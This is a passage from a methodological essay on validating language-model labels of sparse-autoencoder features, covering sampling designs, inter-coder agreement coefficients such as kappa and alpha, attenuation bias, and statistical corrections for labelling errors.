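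The design does support Liu and Deng's narrower point that features at the two extremes differ. Their ablations also support this, since removing a semantic feature nearly always changed the score of its top token more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size. But an auditor who ablates whole categories also ablates the borderline features, and so needs an error rate that includes them. A sample of only suspicious cases, such as the worst-rated explanations that Li and colleagues reviewed, would overestimate that rate.

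### Farahat's protocol, applied to features

Farahat proposes a full protocol for such checks, designed for economists who use language-model labels in regressions. Most of it carries over to features.

| Step | Job postings | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | One definition of remote work that covers hybrid and field jobs | The frozen codebook, with its borderline examples |
| Cells | Ten groups, ordered by how likely a posting is to get the label given its industry, experience level and contract type | Groups based on properties known for every feature, such as how often the adapter steers it |
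| Both columns | Postings with and without the label, from every cell | Features with and without the label, from every cell |
| Two readers | A person and a language model, who work separately and quote the deciding phrase | Two people, or a person and a model other than the labeller, who quote the deciding passage |
| Hidden outcome | No pay, label or cell on the sheet, and postings in random order | No ablation result, steering frequency, label or cell, and features in random order |
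| Two waves | A pilot of 150 to 300, then more checks where errors do most damage | The same |

Farahat has some evidence that hiding the outcome matters. He first read 200 postings with the salary visible and later reread them without it. The relationship between pay and whether he called a posting remote was about three times as steep when he could see the salary. The 95% interval for the difference only just excludes zero, so this result is tentative. The language model that served as second reader showed no such effect.

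Hiding the outcome is easier with features, because the ablation result isn't part of the text that coders read. Random order matters if the auditor has stratified by effect, since coders who receive all the influential features in one batch may guess what those features have in common. Ferrao and colleagues do not report whether their coder already knew the ablation results.

An auditor can also hide too much. Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6 to 12% of postings this also removed the words that showed whether the job was remote. Deleting only the pay amounts solved the problem. For features, the auditor should remove the loss figures and keep the passages and promoted tokens.

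The pilot determines where to spend the rest of the budget. Farahat uses a rule from survey sampling called Neyman allocation, which sets the number of checks in group $s$ in proportion to

$$N_s \times S_s,$$

where $N_s$ is the size of the group and $S_s$ measures how much errors there vary in their influence on the result. For features, $S_s$ is the standard deviation of the labelling error (1 for a miss, −1 for a false positive, 0 for a correct label) multiplied by the distance of the feature's effect from the category's average. If 50,000 rarely steered features have an $S_s$ of 1 and 2,000 often steered ones have an $S_s$ of 25, both groups get the same number of checks.

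If the pilot found no errors in a group, that group's $S_s$ would be zero and it would get no further checks, although the pilot may have been too small to find any. Farahat therefore assumes an error rate of $3/n$ in such groups. In simulated audits of the job postings, Neyman allocation reduced the variance of the corrected pay gap for remote jobs by 21 to 42% compared with a fixed split between the groups. With a better set of labels, the reduction was 6 to 19%.

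Misses should usually get most of the second-wave checks if the pilot shows that they are numerous or have unusual effects, as they did in the job postings. But a pilot can be too small to show either. In one simulation with random errors, 400 checks turned up only four misses, and Farahat's method fell back on checking both columns. If a feature's probability of selection is $\pi_1$ in the pilot and $\pi_2$ in the second wave, its overall probability is $1-(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)$. With probabilities of 1% and 5%, this is about 6%, so each selected feature represents about 17 features.

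Farahat's shortcut reduces how much a person has to read. The person reads every case that the model reader puts in the category or marks as ambiguous, and a random sample of the rest. In one such sample of 38 postings, Farahat overturned none of the decisions that mattered. When the shortcut is applied to features, the model reader should be a different model from the labeller, because otherwise both may make the same mistakes.

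### What 300, 1,000 and 3,000 checks buy

The uncertainty of a precision estimate depends on how many of the checked features have the label, which can be far fewer than the total. For the 49 labelled features in the 2B alignment sample, the usual 95% interval is

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{49}},$$

or 41 to 69%. The size of the autoencoder hardly matters, so 300 checks say about as much about 16,000 features as about 65,000.

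The next table shows how the intervals would narrow if the error rates in the sample of 300 were the true ones. In the "half and half" design, half of the checked features have the alignment label and half do not. Both designs reweight recall using the known number of labelled features.

| Checks | Design | Precision | Recall | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | simple random | 41–69% | 43–65% | 0.31–0.60 |
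| 300 | half and half | 47–63% | 41–67% | 0.36–0.55 |
| 1,000 | simple random | 47–63% | 48–60% | 0.38–0.53 |
| 1,000 | half and half | 51–59% | 47–61% | 0.40–0.51 |
| 3,000 | simple random | 51–60% | 51–58% | 0.41–0.50 |
| 3,000 | half and half | 53–58% | 50–58% | 0.43–0.48 |

For precision, 300 checks split evenly between labelled and unlabelled features are as good as 1,000 at random. They are slightly worse for recall, because fewer of them fall among the unlabelled features, where the misses are. After 300 random checks, an auditor would know that the labelled difference needs multiplying by between 1.7 and 3.2 to correct for attenuation. After 3,000 checks, the range would be 2.0 to 2.4. This correction assumes that the errors are random.

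Estimating recall takes many more checks for rare categories. If a category holds 2% of features and the labeller catches about half of them, 1,000 random checks estimate recall to within about 22 percentage points, and 3,000 to within about 13. Splitting the unlabelled features by keyword or confidence is likely to help more than tripling the sample.

Human checks cost far more than automated labels. Guo and colleagues paid their two students $25 an hour for about 40 hours each to categorise 500 features, or $4 per feature. At that rate, checking 300 features would cost $1,200 and checking 3,000 would cost $12,000, while all of DeepSeek's labels cost about $20. To estimate the precision of the 2B alignment labels to within 5 percentage points, an auditor would need to check about 380 features with that label. Sampling only from features with that label would cost about $1,500. Drawing from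 all features at random until the sample contained 380 of them would take about 2,300 checks and cost over $9,000, but it would also give a much more precise estimate of recall.

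## Measuring agreement between coders

An auditor who calculates precision and recall treats the human coder's answers as correct. Content analysts usually assume less, namely that if two coders working separately give the same answers, the codebook probably measures something. They summarise the coders' agreement in a coefficient, and reviewers judge the data by conventional thresholds for it. In the simplest case, the coefficient also equals the fraction of a true difference that remains after labelling, so an auditor can use it for more than a pass or fail judgement.

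### Five coefficients for the same table

The simplest coefficient is raw agreement, which for a yes-or-no category and $n$ items is

$$p_o = \frac{TP + TN}{n},$$

the accuracy that Ferrao and colleagues report. For the 2B alignment labels it is 84.7%, barely above the 83% of a labeller that always answers "not alignment".

Coders with very high raw agreement can still differ on the quantity a researcher cares about. In a check for *C²R* (2026), a method for training sparse autoencoders, three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when features would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the explanation scores calculated from those predictions correlated at only 0.74.

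Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by answering at random, each with their own share of yes answers. If $q_L$ is the labeller's share and $q_H$ the human coder's, then

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = q_L q_H + (1-q_L)(1-q_H).$$

In the 2B alignment sample, DeepSeek answered yes for 16.3% of the features and the coder for 17%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.163 × 0.17 + 0.837 × 0.83 = 0.722. Observed agreement is 0.847, so kappa is (0.847 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or 0.45. A labeller that always answers no would agree with the coder on 83% of the features, but its kappa would be zero because its chance agreement is also 83%.

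Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two coders and a yes-or-no category, this becomes

$$\alpha = 1 - (2n-1)\,\frac{FP + FN}{n_0\,n_1},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of yes answers from both coders together and $n_0$ the number of no answers. In Krippendorff's example, two people judge ten items, disagree on four, and give 6 yeses and 14 noes between them. Alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095, so agreeing on six items out of ten is hardly better than chance. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing answers, which helps if some coders answer "cannot tell".

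The Matthews correlation, which Ferrao and colleagues report, is the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a fifth coefficient, AC1, because kappa can be surprisingly low when raw agreement is high. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance,

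$$p_e = 2q(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_L + q_H),$$

which shrinks as the category becomes rarer. For the four samples in the preference-training audit, the coefficients are:

| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Matthews correlation | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 2B, style | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 9B, alignment | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
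| 9B, style | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

Kappa, alpha and the Matthews correlation are nearly equal except for the 9B style labels, where DeepSeek and the coder gave very different numbers of yes answers. AC1 is much higher throughout, but it is a poor measure here because a labeller that never answered "alignment" at 2B would score 0.80, slightly more than DeepSeek did.

With 300 features, these values are imprecise. The 95% interval for kappa in the 2B alignment sample runs from about 0.31 to 0.58. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, gives such intervals for every kappa by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the items at random and recalculating kappa. An auditor can do the same in a few lines of code.

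### Where the thresholds come from

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch divided kappa into bands: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They called the divisions arbitrary, but researchers still cite them as evidence that labels are reliable. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from American court rulings labelled by a language model, uses the bands to describe a kappa of 0.85 as almost perfect agreement between the model and people.

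Content analysts more often use Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and distrust anything lower. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below that level. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) had recommended that computational linguists follow content analysts in using kappa, and they adopted the thresholds along with it. AI researchers now sometimes accept lower values. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable.

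Journals have moved towards these coefficients slowly. *Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses* examined 672 articles published in three leading journals from 1985 to 2014. Later articles were more likely to report a coefficient corrected for chance, and to report one for every variable, although both practices declined slightly in the last few years of that period. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) argued that everyone should use alpha, because researchers don't know which of the many coefficients to choose.

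Only the 2B style labels in the preference-training audit meet Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement is substantial for those labels and moderate for both alignment sets. Agreement for the 9B style labels is moderate when measured with kappa but only fair when measured with alpha.

Auditors can calculate directly how coding errors would affect their audit, instead of relying on such cut-offs, which are open to the objection that they are arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the data are for. A fixed cut-off does stop researchers from choosing a standard after seeing their results. Krippendorff's 0.8 also had a practical basis in how coding errors affect correlations, and comparing ablation effects between categories is a similar use of coded data, but that basis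 is a rough observation about other people's data.

### Rare categories

Kappa also depends on how common the category is, so the same two coders, with the same skill, can get a high kappa on a common category and a low one on a rare category. Critics call this a paradox, and it led to alternatives such as AC1. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that could trigger a reader's cognitive biases, reports a mean kappa of 0.53 between two trained annotators over nine categories, and notes that kappa's sensitivity to rare categories has been known since work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990.

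The table shows the size of the effect when two coders each recognise 90% of the features that belong to a category, wrongly include 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. The last column gives the attenuation factor for either coder's labels, measured against the true labels.

| Share of features in the category | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
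| 50% | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

As the category becomes rarer, raw agreement and AC1 rise while the labels get worse at separating the groups. In the last row, about three quarters of the true difference disappears although AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is more useful than raw agreement or AC1 to an auditor comparing ablation effects, because the auditor needs to know how mixed the labelled groups are. The critics are right that careful coders can still get a low kappa, and their objection is stronger when researchers use kappa to compare the skill of coders who worked on different categories.

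An average over categories can therefore also mislead. In *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), two annotators classified entries in language-processing competitions. The paper reports average kappas from 0.85 to 0.96 for its five sets of labels, but notes that these averages hide lower values for rare labels. So an auditor studying honesty needs the kappa for the honesty label, even if the average is high.

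### From kappa to bias

Kappa and the attenuation factor come from the same quantity. Let

$$C = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{n^2},$$

which is the covariance of the two columns of labels. Then some algebra gives

$$\text{attenuation factor} = \frac{C}{q_L(1-q_L)}, \qquad \text{kappa} = \frac{2C}{q_L(1-q_H) + q_H(1-q_L)}.$$

If the labeller and the human coder put the same share of features in the category, $q_L$ equals $q_H$ and the two expressions are identical. At a kappa of 0.5, random errors then make the measured difference between the category and the rest half the true difference. They shrink it by a fifth at Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8 and by a third at his threshold of 0.667. These figures assume that the human labels are correct and that the auditor compares only two groups.

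When the shares differ, kappa can be well off the mark:

| Labels | Labeller's yes answers | Coder's yes answers | Kappa | Attenuation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 49 | 51 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 2B, style | 74 | 94 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 9B, alignment | 51 | 38 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 9B, style | 28 | 67 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

When the labeller assigns a category to fewer than half the features, kappa understates how much of a difference the labels preserve if the labeller includes fewer features than the coder, and overstates it if the labeller includes more. The 9B style labels have the lowest kappa of the four sets but rank second on how much of a difference they preserve, because most of the few features that DeepSeek included were correct.

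Labels with the same kappa can preserve very different shares of the true difference. Suppose 200 of 1,000 features belong to the category. A cautious labeller picks only 100 of the 200, while a generous one picks all 200 and another 160 that don't belong. Both have a kappa of 0.62, but the cautious labels preserve 89% of the true difference and the generous ones 56%. An auditor who has the full table of counts should therefore calculate the attenuation factor from it, and use kappa as a stand-in only when a paper reports nothing else.

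Selective errors break the link even when the shares are equal. Suppose 200 of 1,000 features are style features with an average effect of 10, and the rest have no effect. The labeller also picks 200 features, of which 120 are really style, so kappa is 0.5. What the auditor reports depends on which 80 style features the labeller missed:

| Average effect of the missed style features | Average with the label | Average without it | Reported difference |
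|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 (random misses) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The true difference is 10 and the four counts are the same in every row. Kappa, alpha, the Matthews correlation and AC1 therefore each stay the same whether the auditor underestimates the difference by a quarter or by three quarters.

### Patterns in the disagreements

Reidsma and Carletta showed by simulation that the pattern of disagreement can matter more than its amount. They generated 3,000 items, each with one known property and one of five true labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders at agreement levels from a kappa of 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items to predict the corrupted label from the property. They then tested it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels, as researchers normally have to, and then against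 the true ones.

When the imitation coders made random mistakes, the mistakes had little effect on what the network learned. It scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas. But when the coders overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, so at low kappas its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. If the property was very strongly related to the true label, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it happened at kappas that most researchers accept, and with a weak one it could happen above 0.8.

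A learning algorithm can average out random errors in the labels it has to predict, but an audit cannot, because the attenuation stays the same however many features there are. The result also carries a warning that the disagreements must be random noise. This condition does apply to an audit, and Krippendorff had attached it to his 0.8 threshold.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and checking whether one coder's label predicts the other's. This test is useless for yes-or-no labels, because every disagreement is a yes against a no, but an auditor can still count the disagreements in each direction. At 9B, the coder alone labeled 44 features as style, and DeepSeek alone labeled 5. If both kinds of disagreement were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million samples. At 2B, the split was 25 to 5 for style but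 nearly even for alignment, at 24 to 22. DeepSeek was thus consistently less likely than the coder to apply the style label.

That error is systematic but not necessarily selective. It distorts the comparison of style with other features beyond ordinary attenuation only if the style features that DeepSeek did not label as style have unusual effects. To find out, an auditor has to compare the disagreements with the features' ablation effects or, after a set ablation, with how often the adapter steers each feature. Reidsma and Carletta quote Krippendorff's similar advice to measure reliability for "distinctions that matter" and to test how unreliable data would change the conclusion.

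### When the human coder is wrong too

All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, although in the preference-training audit they come from a single coder. Having that coder answer the same questions again would reveal occasional slips, but not errors the coder makes consistently. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions to each annotator and calculated a kappa between the two sets of answers, but five questions are very few even for detecting slips.

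With a second coder, the auditor can estimate how good the human standard is. Assume that the labeller and the human coder make independent errors, so that among features which truly belong to the category, and among those which don't, a mistake by one says nothing about whether the other was also wrong. Write $r_{LH}$ for the correlation between the labeller's and the human's answers, and $r_{LT}$ and $r_{HT}$ for each one's correlation with the truth. Then

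$$r_{LH} = r_{LT} \times r_{HT}.$$

If two human coders are of equal quality, their labels correlate with each other at $r_{HT}^2$, where $r_{HT}$ is each coder's correlation with the truth. The square root of their agreement therefore gives $r_{HT}$. Dividing $r_{LH}$, the labeller's correlation with a human coder, by $r_{HT}$ gives the labeller's correlation with the truth.

A labeller can agree with people more than they agree with each other, possibly because it is more accurate than they are. If two equally accurate people make independent errors and their labels correlate at 0.53, each correlates with the truth at 0.73, so a perfect labeller would also correlate with either of them at 0.73. Human agreement is therefore not a ceiling for models, although it is commonly read as one. *BAIT*, for example, treats the agreement between its two annotators as the practical limit for a model.

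Agreement between people on tasks like an auditor's varies widely. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues steered features of Gemma-3 4B and had two people check 191 of the resulting texts for a described effect. *From Input to Output* (2026) had two people judge interpretations of 40 autoencoder features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers. They passed or failed each interpretation and chose a label for the relation within it. Mai and colleagues had two experts sort features into categories.

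*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026), by Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, is the study furthest from interpretability, but what it labels is perhaps the closest to a concept such as honesty. Two people read 567 descriptions of rituals and recorded whether participants sang, danced, marched or otherwise moved in time with each other.

| Study | What two people judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
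|---|---|---|---|
| Danilov and colleagues | whether a text shows a steering effect | 93% | 0.85 |
| *From Input to Output* | whether an interpretation passes | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Mai and colleagues | a feature's category | 84% | 0.79 |
| *From Input to Output* | a label for the relation | 70% | 0.58 |
| Goodall and colleagues | six kinds of synchrony in rituals | 89% | 0.57 (mean) |
| *BAIT* | nine triggers of bias in news | not given | 0.53 (mean) |

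*SalamahBench* cautions that kappas for questions with two answers are not strictly comparable with kappas for questions with many. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Danilov and colleagues sampled fixed numbers of texts with and without the effect for each feature, and their kappa of 0.85 describes that sample. They did reweight the figures for their automatic judge, which had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98 against one of the two human coders.

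Even so, the difference between 0.85 and 0.57 is probably real. Checking a text for an effect someone has already described is easier than deciding whether a loosely written account of a ritual mentions coordinated movement. In the ritual study, kappa ranged from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for general movement. Sorting features by abstract concept may well be closer to the difficult end, where the kappas between Kim and colleagues' experts (0.48 to 0.66) also fall.

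There was no second coder at 2B, but these figures give a plausible range for how well one would have agreed with the author. If that agreement had been 0.85, the author's correlation with the truth would be about 0.92, and DeepSeek's would be 0.45 / 0.92, or 0.49. With agreement of 0.57, the two correlations would be 0.75 and 0.59. If the author included about the right number of features, the attenuation factor would rise in the same proportion, from 0.46 to between 0.49 and 0.60. Independent human errors make the labeller look worse than it is, so an auditor who divides by 0.46 to undo the attenuation will overcorrect.

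For the 2B style labels, the lower figure is impossible under these assumptions, because DeepSeek's correlation with the author was 0.764 and even a perfect labeller could reach only 0.755 with a coder of that quality. Either the author was more reliable on style than the coders in the ritual study, which is easy to believe for punctuation and lists, or the author and DeepSeek made some of the same mistakes.

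Shared mistakes reverse the direction of the bias. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, coder $i$'s answer about item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value and the other terms are the errors due to the item, the coder and the moment. If one coder's answer is subtracted from another's, $\beta_j$ cancels along with the truth. Two coders misled by the same item agree, and no coefficient calculated from their answers can reveal it.

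In the preference-training audit, a wrong explanation can mislead every coder who reads it. Suppose DeepSeek and two human coders each correlate at 0.8 with a careful reading of the explanations, and that reading correlates at 0.7 with what the features really are. Any two of the three then correlate at 0.64, and the square-root calculation gives DeepSeek a correlation with the truth of 0.8. The real figure is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Adding a second coder who reads the same explanations would therefore make the labels look more trustworthy without testing whether the explanations describe the features correctly, which is the step most likely to have gone wrong.

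Coders can also make the same mistake because they saw the same suggestion. Mai and colleagues' kappa of 0.79 may partly reflect a shared tendency to accept GPT-4o's proposed categories. The annotators for *SalamahBench* likewise confirmed or rejected a proposed category. They made the same decision for 94% of 291 prompts, but the paper notes that this measures acceptance of the proposed category, not whether two people would have chosen it themselves.

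It is less clear whether a labeller and a person tend to make the same mistakes when both see only the text. Goodall and colleagues found that language models did worse on the kinds of synchrony that people disagreed about. The correlation between human kappa and the models' F1 score was 0.61, which suggests that the same questions are difficult for both. But people tended to overlook synchrony, while most of the models reported synchrony that wasn't there. The models also agreed with one another far less than the two people did, with an average kappa of 0.23. The seven models included two very small ones and are all older than today's best, so that gap is weak evidence about a current labeller. The opposite tendencies give people and models unequal shares of yes answers, and when a labeller includes too many features, its kappa overstates how much of the true difference its labels preserve.

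## Correcting the estimate with human-checked features

Researchers who check some of a classifier's labels by hand usually report its accuracy and then analyse all the labels as if they were correct. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies, most of them in communication journals, that used trained text classifiers. They found that 85% of the studies reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only 19% noted that misclassification could affect their results, and only one corrected for it.

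An auditor can use the same checks to correct the estimate. Correction methods differ mainly in what they assume about the labeller's mistakes. Almost all need a separate effect for each feature, which ablating the features as a set doesn't provide.

### Methods that assume random errors

The simplest correction divides the labelled difference by the attenuation factor. For the 2B alignment labels, the factor is 0.46, so a labelled difference of 1.0 between alignment features and the rest would be corrected to 1.0 / 0.46, or 2.2. But after only 300 random checks of the labels, the corrected difference could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.2, even if the auditor measured the labelled difference perfectly.

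With more than two categories, the auditor inverts the whole confusion matrix. Bachl and Scharkow brought corrections of this kind to content analysis in *Correcting Measurement Error in Content Analysis* (2017). Let each row of a matrix $A$ give the true make-up of one labelled set, let $m$ be the average effects of the labelled sets, and let $\mu$ be the average effects of the true categories. If errors are random within each true category, then

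$$m = A\mu, \qquad \mu = A^{-1}m.$$

Take the invented case in which the true effects are 10 for style, 2 for honesty and 0 for other features:

| Labelled set | Really style | Really honesty | Really other | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| style | 90% | 2% | 8% | 9.04 |
| honesty | 10% | 55% | 35% | 2.10 |
| other | 4% | 6% | 90% | 0.52 |

Inverting this matrix recovers 10, 2 and 0 exactly. But if the coders' sample from the honesty set contained 15% style features and 30% other features, the same calculation would give an effect of 1.05 for honesty, about half its true value. Sampling errors of 5 percentage points are ordinary, since 100 checks of the honesty set would estimate a share of 10% only to within about 6 points. The inversion magnifies such errors, especially when the labelled sets have similar make-ups.

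Battaglia and colleagues derive a correction that needs only the false positives. In the simplest regression, with one yes-or-no label and an intercept, it reduces to

$$\text{corrected difference} = \text{labelled difference} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{q(1-q)}\right),$$

where $F$ is the share of all features that are false positives and $q$ is the share with the label. The derivation assumes that errors are rare and unrelated to the effect. It also assumes that they are unrelated to the other variables in the regression, which for the intercept means about as many false positives as misses.

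The 2B alignment labels satisfy the last condition, with 22 false positives and 24 misses, but their errors are not rare. The formula corrects a labelled difference of 1.0 to 1.5, whereas dividing by the attenuation factor gives 2.2. The formula in effect replaces $1/(1-x)$ with $1+x$, which is accurate only when $x$ is small. For the 9B style labels, which have 5 false positives and 44 misses, the formula gives 1.2, whereas dividing by the attenuation factor gives 1.5.

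The formula works well when the classifier is very accurate and the dataset is very large. Battaglia and colleagues simulated 25,000 units with 1.2% of labels wrong and 1,000 human checks. The correction raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from about 5% to nearly 95%.

Calibration makes fuller use of the checked features. Fong and Tyler proposed one version in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates* (2021). Applied to an audit, it has four steps:

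1. Among the checked features, regress the reference label on the labeller's label and on other known properties, such as how often the adapter steers the feature.
2. Use this regression to predict every feature's category as a number, roughly the probability that it belongs to style.
3. Regress the features' effects on these predictions.
4. Combine the result with an estimate from the checked features alone, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

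With the label as the only predictor, the prediction is $P$ for labelled features and $1-N$ for the others. The difference is $P+N-1$, so the third step just divides by this attenuation factor. Calibration improves on that when other properties help to identify the category. It also makes no assumption about the distribution of the effects, which helps when a few features have very large effects. But its intervals can be too narrow when the checked features are a tiny part of the data, as Battaglia and colleagues found for methods of this type in the same simulation.

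All these corrections fail if errors are selective, which is why dividing by the attenuation factor failed in the remote-work data. Comparing the effects of caught and missed features can reveal the problem, but if the effects look similar, the sample may be too small to show a difference.

Canen and Enamorado do without human labels altogether. They split the data at random into two halves and match each unit in the first half with the most similar unit in the second. They then measure both and use the second measurement as an instrument for the first. For a label $l$, its match's label $l'$ and an effect $\delta$, the estimate is

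$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(l',\,\delta)}{\mathrm{Cov}(l',\,l)}.$$

If the errors in the two measurements are independent and average zero, they cancel. The method works even when the errors are related to a unit's own outcome. In simulations with 50,000 documents, little noise and a true coefficient of −2, the typical error fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed a study that had used a language model to measure Chinese firms' political risk from more than 418,000 exchanges with investors. The correction increased the estimated effect of that risk on the firms' spending to relieve poverty.

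This approach suits a labeller whose answers vary at random from one run to the next. It can't correct a labeller that consistently mislabels "honesty", because it corrects towards the labeller's own average answer. When Canen and Enamorado gave all documents the same error, the correction only reduced the typical error from 1.50 to 1.43.

Yes-or-no labels create a further problem if the target is the human category. Labeling errors can only exclude features that belong to the category or include features that don't, so they don't average zero within either group. Even if the errors are independent, the estimate then equals the true difference divided by the gap between recall and the rate of wrong inclusion. With the error rates of the 2B alignment labels, the estimate would be 2.3 times the true difference.

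### Methods that model selective errors

Multiple imputation treats the reference labels of unchecked features as missing data. The auditor uses the checked features to model how likely each category is, given the label, the effect and other properties. The auditor then draws a category for every unchecked feature from these probabilities, calculates the difference between categories, and repeats the procedure many times. The final estimate is the average over the $M$ draws, and its variance is

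$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B,$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a draw and $B$ is the variance between draws.

The model that imputes categories has to include each feature's effect as a predictor. Otherwise, the imputed categories look more alike in their effects than the real ones. For example, if the labeller tends to miss influential style features, the model can learn from the checked features that an unlabelled feature with a large effect may well be style.

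Maximum likelihood, the method that TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend, fits everything at once. Let $t_i$ be the reference label of feature $i$ (1 for style, 0 otherwise), $l_i$ the labeller's label and $\delta_i$ the effect. The contribution of a checked feature to the likelihood is

$$f(\delta_i \mid t_i)\; p(l_i \mid t_i, \delta_i)\; p(t_i),$$

and that of an unchecked feature is the same product summed over both possible categories,

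$$\sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} f(\delta_i \mid t)\; p(l_i \mid t, \delta_i)\; p(t).$$

The first factor describes how effects differ between categories, which is what the auditor wants to know. The middle factor is the error model, which predicts the label from the true category and the effect $\delta_i$. Including $\delta_i$ allows for selective errors, while leaving it out assumes that errors are random. The last factor is how common each category is. A computer then searches for the parameters that make all the observed labels and effects most probable.

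TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared these methods on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 units, 100 to 400 human labels and a classifier that was only 72 to 74% accurate. The simulations most like an audit used the label as an explanatory variable. With random errors, the uncorrected estimate was much too close to zero, while calibration, imputation and maximum likelihood all gave estimates centred on the true value. With selective errors, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Calibration was nearly as far off with few human labels, but imputation and maximum likelihood still gave estimates centred on the true value. Maximum likelihood was more precise than imputation.

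A fourth method, which uses only the classifier's error rates and not the individual human labels, was biased in both cases. An auditor who has only a published validation table has similarly limited information. Using the human-labelled units alone gave correct but imprecise estimates in every simulation, so TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to try that first.

They also give a real example of selective error. Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, rates how toxic a comment is. On 448,000 comments from news sites, it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels to explain which comments disclosed an identity, they missed a relationship between disclosure and likes that they found with the human labels. When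 they instead tried to explain toxicity, they found a small negative effect of likes with Perspective's labels but none with the human labels. Maximum likelihood corrected both errors using human labels for a random 10,000 comments, far more than an auditor of features is likely to have.

Maximum likelihood depends on the auditor specifying the right model. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues left a relevant variable out of the error model, some of the bias remained. When they made the outcome less normally distributed, the method still handled random errors but became biased under selective ones. Ablation effects are probably far from normal, since a few features may account for most of the change in loss. An auditor should therefore choose a distribution that allows for extreme values and check whether the estimate changes under other distributions.

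### Methods that measure the error directly

The auditor can avoid modelling the errors. If the checked features were chosen at random with known probabilities, the errors among them show how far the labeller's mistakes moved the result, whatever caused those mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, and the design-based supervised learning of Egami and colleagues both use this approach.

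Let $g_i$ be a prediction of the reference label $t_i$, available for every feature. As before, $R_i$ is 1 if coders checked the feature, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they would. The auditor replaces each label with

$$\tilde{t}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(t_i - g_i).$$

For an unchecked feature, $\tilde{t}_i$ is the prediction. For a checked feature, it is the prediction plus the error ($t_i$ minus the prediction) multiplied by the number of features the checked one represents. The average of $\tilde{t}_i$ over all the samples the auditor could have drawn equals $t_i$, however bad the predictions are.

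In basic prediction-powered inference, $g_i$ is the labeller's output. Design-based supervised learning instead trains a model to predict the reference label from the labeller's output and other properties of the feature. To avoid overfitting, it divides the features into groups, typically five, and predicts the reference labels in each group with a model trained on the checked features in the other groups.

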